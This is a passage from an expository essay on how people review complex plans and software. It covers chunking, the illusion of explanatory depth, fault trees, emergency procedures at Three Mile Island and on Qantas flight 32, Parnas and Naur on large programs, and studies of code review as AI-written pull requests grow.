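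The master evidently didn't have a much better memory in general. He recognised groups of pieces that often occur together, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group as one item. Chase and Simon also timed the players and found that they put down related pieces quickly, with longer pauses between bursts. The study had only three players, but later studies confirmed the main result. In the 1990s, Fernand Gobet and Simon combined many such experiments and found that strong players keep a small advantage even on scrambled boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur there by chance.

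An experienced reviewer has a similar advantage when a plan consists of procedures she knows. She can read "evacuate the east wing" as one item, while a newcomer has to think about doors, stairs and a meeting point. If a computer produced an equally good plan from unfamiliar combinations of actions, she might lose much of that advantage.

Chunks also hide the relations inside them. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who only wants to know how fast she is going can treat speed as one number on a dial. To work out how her speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, she has to unpack the chunk and consider speed, distance and time together. Likewise, a reviewer who reads "evacuate the east wing" as one item won't notice that the evacuation uses the same stairs as the fire crew unless she thinks about what it involves.

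### Simplified pictures of a problem

Chunking keeps all the parts in some form, but people also leave parts out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person planning a route notes only those obstacles that are worth the effort. They define the value of a simplified picture *c* as

value of *c* = *U*(π<sub>*c*</sub>) − |*c*|,

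where π<sub>*c*</sub> is the best plan according to the simplified picture, *U*(π<sub>*c*</sub>) is how well this plan does in the real world, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles in the picture.

Suppose that a maze has seven obstacles and each step costs one point. A player who ignores all seven heads straight for the goal, bumps into a wall and needs 20 steps. If she notes just that wall, she needs 12. The other six obstacles are out of her way, so noting them doesn't shorten the route:

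| Obstacles noted | Steps taken | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −20 − 0 = −20 |
| The one in the way | 12 | −12 − 1 = −13 |
| All seven | 12 | −12 − 7 = −19 |

In the first experiment, 161 people recruited online moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles and asked people to rate how aware they had been of each one on an eight-point scale. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth noting according to the model. This could have been because those obstacles were close to the route, so the researchers designed further mazes in which some obstacles far from the best route were important for choosing it. They then showed 78 people two possible obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model helped to predict whether they answered correctly, and leaving it out of a combined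 analysis reduced the fit more than leaving out any of ten alternative explanations.

Ho's model describes which obstacles people note, but not how they identify them. Chen and colleagues' rival model, in which people note walls only as an imagined route approaches them, predicted people's memory in one of Ho's experiments about equally well, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.93. The models' predictions differ when a distant wall blocks one of two promising routes. Ho's model predicts that people will note that wall, while Chen's predicts that they will note it only if they happen to imagine taking the blocked route.

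When a simplified picture leaves out something that matters, a plan based on it can still look perfect to the person who made it. Ho and colleagues imagine someone who plans to pull a coffee table across the living room without thinking about the couch behind her. She stumbles over the couch when she carries out the plan. Going through the plan again beforehand wouldn't have helped, because the couch wasn't in her picture of the room. Engineers can make the same mistake. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) attributes early failures of the DC-10 airliner to designers who hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

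People under pressure may simplify a task without meaning to. In *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005), Graeme Halford warned that an overloaded worker may give up or, more seriously, fall back on a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision. A supervisor would find the second reaction harder to notice because the worker still produces an answer. Halford based this warning on his laboratory results and didn't observe these reactions in a workplace.

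### How well people judge their own understanding

A reviewer can ask for help if she knows she has lost track. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people know when they don't understand something. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zip and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than they had before trying to explain.

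Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found it in children and experts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. For example, a tenant who can predict everything her central heating will do might think she knows how its parts work together until someone asks her about the valves.

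Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Ratings may therefore fall because people become more modest in general, not necessarily because they have discovered particular gaps. That modesty is useful in an overconfident reviewer, but it doesn't tell her which parts of the plan she has misunderstood.

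Receiving an explanation can have the opposite effect to giving one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people seem particularly likely to overestimate how well they understand something that has just been explained to them. The 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The essay argues for this prediction but doesn't test it with an experiment.

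Two experiments suggest that people can be overconfident after reading AI explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training how much each input had contributed to an AI model's individual predictions. The 40 participants in supervised sessions and 107 online workers felt they understood the model less well after being asked how it behaved overall. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who saw a chatbot's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

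The 2025 study measured trust in an answer, not a feeling of understanding. Neither experiment compared AI explanations with equally fluent ones written by people, so AI may be no worse in this respect than a good textbook. But an AI system can produce a long, fluent explanation of any plan, including a bad one, at almost no cost.

### Missing branches

Someone can also understand everything on the page and fail to notice what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. A fault tree sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and engineers use such trees to judge how safe a complex system is. The full tree had six named branches and one for all other problems. College students had to estimate how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree with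 three of the named branches removed:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
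| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "other" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The removed causes belong under "all other problems" in a pruned tree. That branch should have gained 39 points in the first pruned tree but gained only about 6, and in the second it should have gained 53 but gained about 15. People assigned most of the missing failures to the other branches shown. In a follow-up, people who saw pruned trees also judged a car less likely to fail to start, so leaving dangers out of a diagram can make the whole system look safer.

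The researchers repeated the study with 29 professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but the data are somewhat more favourable. On the first pruned tree, the mechanics' "other" category rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, when it should have risen to 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", compared with 16% for the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

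*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons for the error. People may not think of causes the diagram doesn't mention, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Such trust is often reasonable in daily life, but a reviewer whose job is to find omissions can't rely on it.

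Asking people to think of missing causes can help or mislead them. In an experiment from *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who listed more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who listed fewer. Listing many causes was difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few others existed. Later experiments supported this explanation for people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had thought of.

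### Reviewing another planner's work

A reviewer usually starts by reading the author's headings, groupings and list of dangers, which puts her in much the same position as the students with the pruned trees. She could instead write down what might go wrong before opening the plan, and then look for each item. She should judge the result by what she found, since searching hard doesn't mean that little is missing. If she knows the subject less well than the author, her list will have gaps too, so several reviewers with different backgrounds would probably do better if they made their lists separately.

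She can test her understanding by choosing a few branches, writing down what each step is for and what will happen if it fails, and checking her answers against a simulation or with someone who knows. Just reading the author's explanation might make her more confident without making her answers more accurate. None of the experiments above tested these methods on people approving real plans, but they are easy enough to try on plans that contain deliberate mistakes.

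Reviewers who divide a plan among themselves can miss conflicts between its parts, like the one over the concert organisers' only van. *Facts vs. Fears* gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables weren't kept apart. Five reviewers who each checked one system could have approved all five, because the danger came from where the cables ran in relation to each other.

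## Field records: contingency plans in emergencies

Written procedures covered most of the faults that operators faced in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but not the combination of them.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat for days and needs cooling. Backup pumps started, but closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators for the first eight minutes. Meanwhile, pressure rose in the circuit that carried water through the reactor, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

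More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. A control panel light went out, and the operators concluded that the relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped, and the valve was still open. No gauge measured how much water covered the fuel, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up towards the open valve. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted.

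The plant's procedures were event-based, meaning that each one covered a named accident and operators had to recognise the accident to find the right page. The procedure for a loss of coolant described falling pressure and a falling level in the pressuriser, but the operators saw falling pressure and a rising level. The hot pipe beyond the relief valve was another sign of a coolant loss, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and they were used to high readings there.

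President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that even senior operators didn't understand the plant deeply enough to deal with such a confusing situation. It called the relevant procedures "at least very confusing" and thought operators could read them as recommending the wrong actions. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the plant's steam system, had noticed that operators wrongly shut off emergency cooling in an earlier, similar accident. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but nobody had done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island 13 months later.

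The Kemeny Commission blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures for turning a minor incident into a serious accident. The engineer's memo is the strongest evidence of institutional failure, because it shows that someone had already worked out the branch the operators needed, but it never reached their control room.

### From events to functions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had plants rewrite their emergency procedures. Its 1982 *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* described function-oriented procedures, which let operators keep a plant safe without first diagnosing the event. Engineers also call these procedures symptom-based, because operators start from instrument readings. A safety function is something the plant must keep doing no matter what has broken. The guidelines for Westinghouse's reactors list six, in order of priority: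 keep the chain reaction stopped, cool the core, carry heat away through the steam generators, keep the reactor vessel intact, keep the containment building intact, and hold the right amount of coolant.

A small count shows how much this can save. Suppose that a plant has 30 components that can fail, and that its engineers want a separate procedure for every combination of up to four faults:

| Faults at the same time | Combinations |
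|---|---|
| One | 30 |
| Two | 435 |
| Three | 4,060 |
| Four | 27,405 |
| Total | 31,930 |

Now suppose they instead write a procedure for each of the six functions at each of three degrees of trouble, which makes 18 procedures. The functions can still be in trouble in thousands of combinations, but the order of priority determines which procedure comes first, much as the concert organisers' ranked list determined who got the van.

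The method works because many faults call for the same first response. A broken pipe, a failed pump and a stuck valve can all leave the core short of water, and in each case the operators should add more. At Three Mile Island, the pressure and temperature readings together showed that water in the reactor circuit was close to boiling. If the operators had followed a rule to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was well below its boiling point, they would probably have saved the core without knowing about the valve.

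The 18 procedures are longer than event procedures because each must list alternatives in case the first pump or valve doesn't work. Some functions also conflict. Cold water protects the core but can crack a hot reactor vessel. The plant is therefore only nearly decomposable into its functions, and the procedure writers have to deal with the exceptions. Operators also need instruments that measure the functions themselves, so the NRC required better ways to detect a core that was running short of water.

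*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concluded that the new approach could in theory produce effective guidance, but raised a concern about different accidents with the same symptoms. For example, a broken pipe inside the containment building and a broken tube in a steam generator both lower the pressure. If the tube breaks, radioactive water can escape from the building unless operators close off the damaged generator. Adding water is right in both cases, but operators still need to diagnose the accident soon afterwards.

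One answer is to keep both kinds of procedure. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe a two-track design at the Point Lepreau plant in Canada. In one track, operators who recognise the cause use the procedure for it, if one exists. The other track starts from the plant's critical safety readings. Owners of American boiling-water reactors explained in NEI Magazine that their symptom-based procedures apply even to very unlikely sequences, because they aren't limited to accidents that analysts have worked out in advance. The owners also have separate procedures for responding to particular alarms.

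Each nuclear plant adapted general guidelines to its own equipment and could introduce new mistakes in doing so. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, staff inspected emergency procedures at 28 plants and then planned inspections for the rest.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments cut about 650 wires and pierced a wing and its fuel tank, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

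The A380's monitoring system displays each alert with a procedure for dealing with it. The system ranks the alerts, and pilots are supposed to finish the most important procedure before starting the next, unless a more important alert interrupts them. One pilot flies while the other reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. ATSB reconstructed what happened from flight data and the crew's memories, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound:

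| Minutes after the first alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The crew check whether the monitoring system itself is working |
| 17 | The aircraft enters a holding pattern |
| 36 | The crew reach the end of the list of alerts |
| 44 | They start the auxiliary power unit to try to restore electricity |
| 73 | They have finished all the required procedures and are beginning to understand the damage |
| 106 | The aircraft lands |

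The investigators put the time for the initial procedures at about 50 minutes.

Crew members gave very different counts of the alerts. In Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 engine emergency*, David Evans, a senior check captain on board, recalled 43 messages in the first minute and perhaps ten more afterwards. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, said in *QF32* (Shorrock, 2019) that the crew worked through about 100 checklists in the air and 20 on the ground, compared with perhaps four in a simulator session. Repeats may explain part of the difference. Nearly all the early alerts cleared and came back 27 seconds later, and when the crew reset the fuel computers, procedures they had already finished reappeared on the screen.

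The crew first had to decide how long to spend on the list. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport while they worked. De Crespigny recalled in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) that every ten minutes they discussed whether to continue with the checklists or land. He said he would have landed at once if the wing had been on fire.

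The crew also had to decide whether to believe the alerts. The debris had hit the left side, but some alerts concerned the hydraulic system powered by the right-hand engines. They checked the displays for those engines and that system, decided that the monitoring system was probably working, and kept following its procedures. They were more suspicious about fuel. One fuel system display stayed on screen for eight minutes while they tried to make sense of it, and they refused to transfer fuel because they didn't know which pipes were intact. Evans remembered one message telling them to move fuel out of the tail, followed by another saying that the transfer wasn't available.

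Airbus later told the investigators that every alert corresponded to an actual condition of the aircraft. De Crespigny said he learned months afterwards that most of the hydraulic and brake warnings had been wrong. Both accounts could be right, because an alert could have a real cause and still misreport the equipment. He explained that the computers often couldn't distinguish a reading of zero from a cut wire. The plan included a response to each reading but didn't allow for so many false ones.

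The landing calculation had a different problem. The crew's computer program lengthened the landing distance for each failed system and added a safety margin. It applied this margin once per failure if the aircraft was at or below its maximum landing weight, but only once in total if the aircraft was heavier. The crew first entered nine failures and the maximum landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier. The program therefore applied the margin nine times, which would more than double the distance if the margin were 10%, for instance. The calculated distance was longer than the runway, so the program gave no answer. When the crew entered the true weight, the program calculated that the aircraft could land with 100 metres to spare. Airbus later calculated that, with full braking, it would have had 1,700 metres to spare.

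De Crespigny admitted to Shorrock that he had eventually lost his mental picture of the aircraft. When he asked whether anyone understood the fuel system, nobody answered. He then stopped trying to identify every failure and asked what still worked. In Flight Safety Australia's *The lessons of history*, he compared this to building a Cessna, a small, simple aircraft, from the remaining parts. It needed wings, enough engines and fuel, electricity and brakes. His list resembles the nuclear engineers' list of functions, but he made his during the emergency.

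Before landing, the crew lowered the flaps and wheels in stages, checking after each one that they could still control the aircraft. They couldn't explain all the damage, but these tests let them predict how the aircraft would handle at landing speed, which was what they most needed to understand.

The A380 needs only two pilots, but five were on board because two were there to assess others. The ATSB thought the captain and first officer would probably have managed alone, though they might have taken longer. Evans said nobody could know. The outcome also owed much to the aircraft, which simulator tests found had enough working systems left to fly and land safely.

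After the aircraft landed, one engine kept running because the damage had cut off every normal way of stopping it. This was another gap in the plans, as the airport's fire service had no procedure for it. Firefighters stopped the engine with foam about three hours after landing.

### Checklists that don't fit the emergency

Other crews have had less time or less suitable plans. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* compares how checklist writers expect pilots to behave with what happens in practice. It draws on interviews with more than 50 crew members, observations of pilots in simulators, accident reports, and checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines.

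Some crews can't find the right checklist. In 1980, the crew of a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. In 2000, the captain of a Boeing 737 whose instruments gave conflicting speed and height readings found no checklist for that situation, but landed safely because the weather was good.

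Other crews run out of time. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed a strange smell. Burian recommends putting exits at several points in a long checklist, so that a crew running out of time can abandon it and concentrate on landing. The Qantas crew created their own exits by reconsidering every ten minutes.

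Burian also describes a crew who went beyond their checklist with a worse result. The pilots of Alaska Airlines flight 261 had finished every relevant procedure for a problem with the tail and kept trying to fix it. Their efforts apparently made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed into the Pacific. Qantas 32 therefore doesn't show that experienced pilots should trust their own judgement over the checklist.

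We can't tell from accident records how often crews do better by following the checklist or by departing from it, because investigators rarely write long reports about emergencies that end safely. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 emergencies, crews follow the checklist in 900 and crash in nine of those. They depart from it in the other 100 and crash in five. Departing from the checklist is five times as dangerous in this example, yet most of the crashes on file involve crews who followed it. Qantas 32 is a case selected for the opposite reason, since it became famous partly because the crew succeeded.

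Records are better evidence that a particular failure can happen than of how often it does. One case is enough to show that a checklist can take longer than the flight has left, or that a warning light can mislead trained operators. To find out how often such failures happen, researchers would also need to know about the uneventful cases, or give many crews the same emergency in a simulator. But simulators can't always reproduce an emergency. Evans said that Qantas had tried to recreate flight 32's and couldn't.

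### Accidents nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better plans can't prevent every such accident. He thought two properties of a system matter most. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that its designers and operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to pause or make substitutions. A system with both will sooner or later have several small failures that combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they're rare.

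Adding safety devices may not help, because each new device can interact with everything else. Perrow also argued that people on the spot need to be free to investigate and improvise when interactions are unexpected, but that tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed obedience to a central plan. He didn't think an organisation could do both well.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied that some organisations do. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents. A carrier normally has a strict chain of command, but during busy flight operations whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. The crews train constantly, watch one another's work and report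 their own mistakes. On this view, safety depends on how people work together as well as on the written plan.

Neither side had a fair sample, because the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records and Perrow concentrated on accidents. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because he gave no exact way to measure complexity or coupling, and a long safe period doesn't refute a prediction of rare accidents. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island wasn't even a good example of the theory, because ordinary management failures explain it, including the failure to act on warnings. The Babcock & Wilcox memo supports him, since it shows that an engineer had foreseen this accident, but the next one may not be foreseeable.

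Time seems to matter in both theories. The Qantas crew could circle for over an hour, which gave them slack that Perrow thought such systems didn't have. They used it to consult one another, as the Berkeley researchers would recommend. The Swissair crew had only 20 minutes for a 30-minute checklist, so even good teamwork couldn't have let them finish it in time.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he reported many close calls from the arsenal's records. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. This also set off alarms at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing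 that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

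## Field records: reading and reviewing large software

The officer in Wisconsin had time to stop the pilots. In 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to develop a computer system to shoot down nuclear missiles, which people would have had far less time to correct. David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a Pentagon panel on the computing the system would need and resigned in June 1985. In his essays *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

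### Why large programs surprise their authors

Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A shelf that holds 10 and 50 kilograms will also hold 30, because a small change in the load makes only a small change in the strain, so an engineer can test a few loads and calculate the rest. A program that handles orders for 10 and 50 items may fail at 30 if somebody mistyped a rule that applies only to that number.

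Testing every case works only when there are few of them. A program that adds two 32-digit binary numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. Computer chips also have huge numbers of states, but Parnas pointed out that they consist mostly of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test completely. Software has little such repetition.

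Parnas also said that most programmers "think like a computer", writing down what it must do first, then what it must do next. This is easy until the program branches. The programmer then has to remember every way of reaching each point and what each piece of data means there, and eventually she forgets something. It gets harder when a computer does several things at once. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three in about 5.6 trillion. He recalled that one unlucky order of events had kept a space shuttle on the ground.

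Dividing a program into modules, small parts that programmers can analyse separately, reduces how much anyone has to remember. Parnas, a leading advocate of this method, had spent years applying it to a Navy program. He reported that it reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, because people still couldn't foresee all the conditions that arise when modules interact.

Ordinary software works anyway, he explained, because programmers work by trial and error. They test a program, release it when they are finding new errors slowly enough, and keep fixing it while it is in use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make corrections. But nobody could test a missile defence under realistic conditions, the enemy could change its weapons and decoys on the day, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a fault.

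The panel continued without Parnas. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), concluded that the software was achievable. Supporters of the project also pointed to modular design in reply. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed many small computers with separate programs, so that if one failed the rest would keep working.

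That reply deals with independent failures. If a hundred computers all rely on the same wrong assumption about what a decoy looks like, they will fail together. Parnas had seen programs survive partial failures only when the likely failures were predictable and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. The United States never deployed the full system, so nobody found out who was right. His argument is strongest for the minority of software that has to work the first time.

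### What the programmers know

In the same year, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that even a complete and well-explained program leaves out something its readers need. He described a group of programmers who had written a good compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can carry out. A second group wanted to extend it and had its full text with notes, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice.

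The second group proposed several major additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, although the documents discussed them at length. The additions would have worked, but as patches that spoiled the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but so many additions surrounded it that it was no longer useful.

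Naur's other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated program, and couldn't think of any further document that would help them. Programmers at the factories had the documentation and training but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group cleared up easily.

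Naur said the experienced programmers had a "theory" of the program, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of a program can explain how it relates to the activity it supports, justify each part, and see how best to change it. In the terms used for the central heating, they can explain and redirect the program as well as predict it. Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if the program still ran and produced useful results. People notice only when they need a change that nobody can make sensibly.

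He went further and claimed that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone, so a new team should usually throw the program away and start again. The two cases show only that skilled, motivated people can read good documentation and miss the main idea. To support the larger claim, he argued that seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does takes a judgement no rules can express, like recognising a face. But computers now recognise faces without anyone writing down the rules, so the lack of rules doesn't prove that the judgement has to pass from person to person.

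### Code review before and after AI

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared program. This kind of review is less formal than the inspections of the 1970s, in which reviewers met to go through the code together. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied such reviews at Microsoft by observing and interviewing developers, surveying them and their managers, and classifying hundreds of review comments.

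Most people said the main purpose of a code review was to find defects, but fewer of the comments were about defects than people had expected. Reviews also spread knowledge and kept the team aware of what was changing. Reviewers struggled most to understand the change and the reason for it. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can still object to an unclear name, but she is unlikely to notice that the code solves the wrong problem. Approval was therefore weak evidence of correctness even when people wrote all the code.

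With AI, the amount of code has since grown much faster than the number of people available to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached that target after ten months, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

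The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only by half. The share of all pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to a starting point of 100 pull requests, these figures give roughly the following:

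| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People at the company were therefore reviewing more than before and writing more comments in total, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

He and colleagues looked for signs of damage and found none. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and an AI-authored change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix from the same author than by a new feature. These results are reassuring about obvious faults but less informative about subtle ones, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. The study also didn't count security flaws, service failures or code that had become hard to maintain.

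Data from public projects are mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that received pull requests from AI agents, the share merging all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Both findings can be true, because a project that reviewed even one of these pull requests is not counted in the 13%.

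Reviews can also become more common and more superficial at the same time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in public AI research projects kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026 they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on these pull requests as reviewers had in early 2024, and about a third as many on pull requests that used AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This suggests that AI-generated code needed more discussion when somebody did look closely, so cleaner code may not explain the drop in comments.

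### What reviewers say about it

Reviewers' own accounts help explain these figures. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, choosing most of them for their heavy reviewing load. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026 and analysed 2,590 responses.

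Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 71% said they now concentrated more on broad questions such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, since AI could deal with small errors and leave them the interesting part. Others had little choice because there was too much code to read line by line. The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less common:

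| Problem for the reviewer | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

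According to the answers, written descriptions have improved, yet authors are less able to answer questions about their own changes. AI can write a good description of code that the nominal author has never thought through. She may not realise she doesn't understand it until a reviewer asks, much as people overrate their understanding of a zip until they have to explain it. In Naur's terms, perhaps nobody on the team has ever had a theory of that code.

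One interviewee used to check reliable colleagues' work less rigorously, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Another described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the usual way of viewing mail for nearly everyone. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. Interviewees said that such changes often pass their tests, and that only someone who knows the surrounding system can see the harm.

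Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI in their own reviews. Most of these users thought it improved their reviews (78%, against 4% who thought it made them worse) and sped them up (68%, against 11% who thought it slowed them down). Yet none of the study's four measures of AI use or exposure was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. Developers who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

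This doesn't show that AI made things worse, because people with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. The two findings can also both be true. Suppose a developer used to spend five hours a week on ten 30-minute reviews. If AI cuts each review to 21 minutes but the number of reviews doubles, she spends seven hours a week.

In the survey, 54% of respondents said that AI review comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI too much to review properly themselves. Interviewees attributed many of the AI's mistakes to its lack of unwritten knowledge about the program, especially in old code where only some patterns should be copied. Naur thought documents couldn't convey this kind of knowledge. Developers whose teams had tried to write it down often found that helpful, though one complained that AI then enforced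 conventions nobody had meant to be strict.

The most popular remedy was for developers to check their own changes, with or without AI, before asking others to review them. Newman and colleagues measured how helpful people found this, not whether it caught more faults. Only about 9% of the developers they emailed responded, and those who were struggling may have been more willing to respond. The survey and interview results also differed on some points. For instance, interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, while survey respondents said this had become less common.

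### What programmers learn from code they didn't write

A reviewer needs to be able to see what is wrong with code, a skill programmers have traditionally learned by making mistakes and fixing them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects this learning. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could produce complete, correct answers. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

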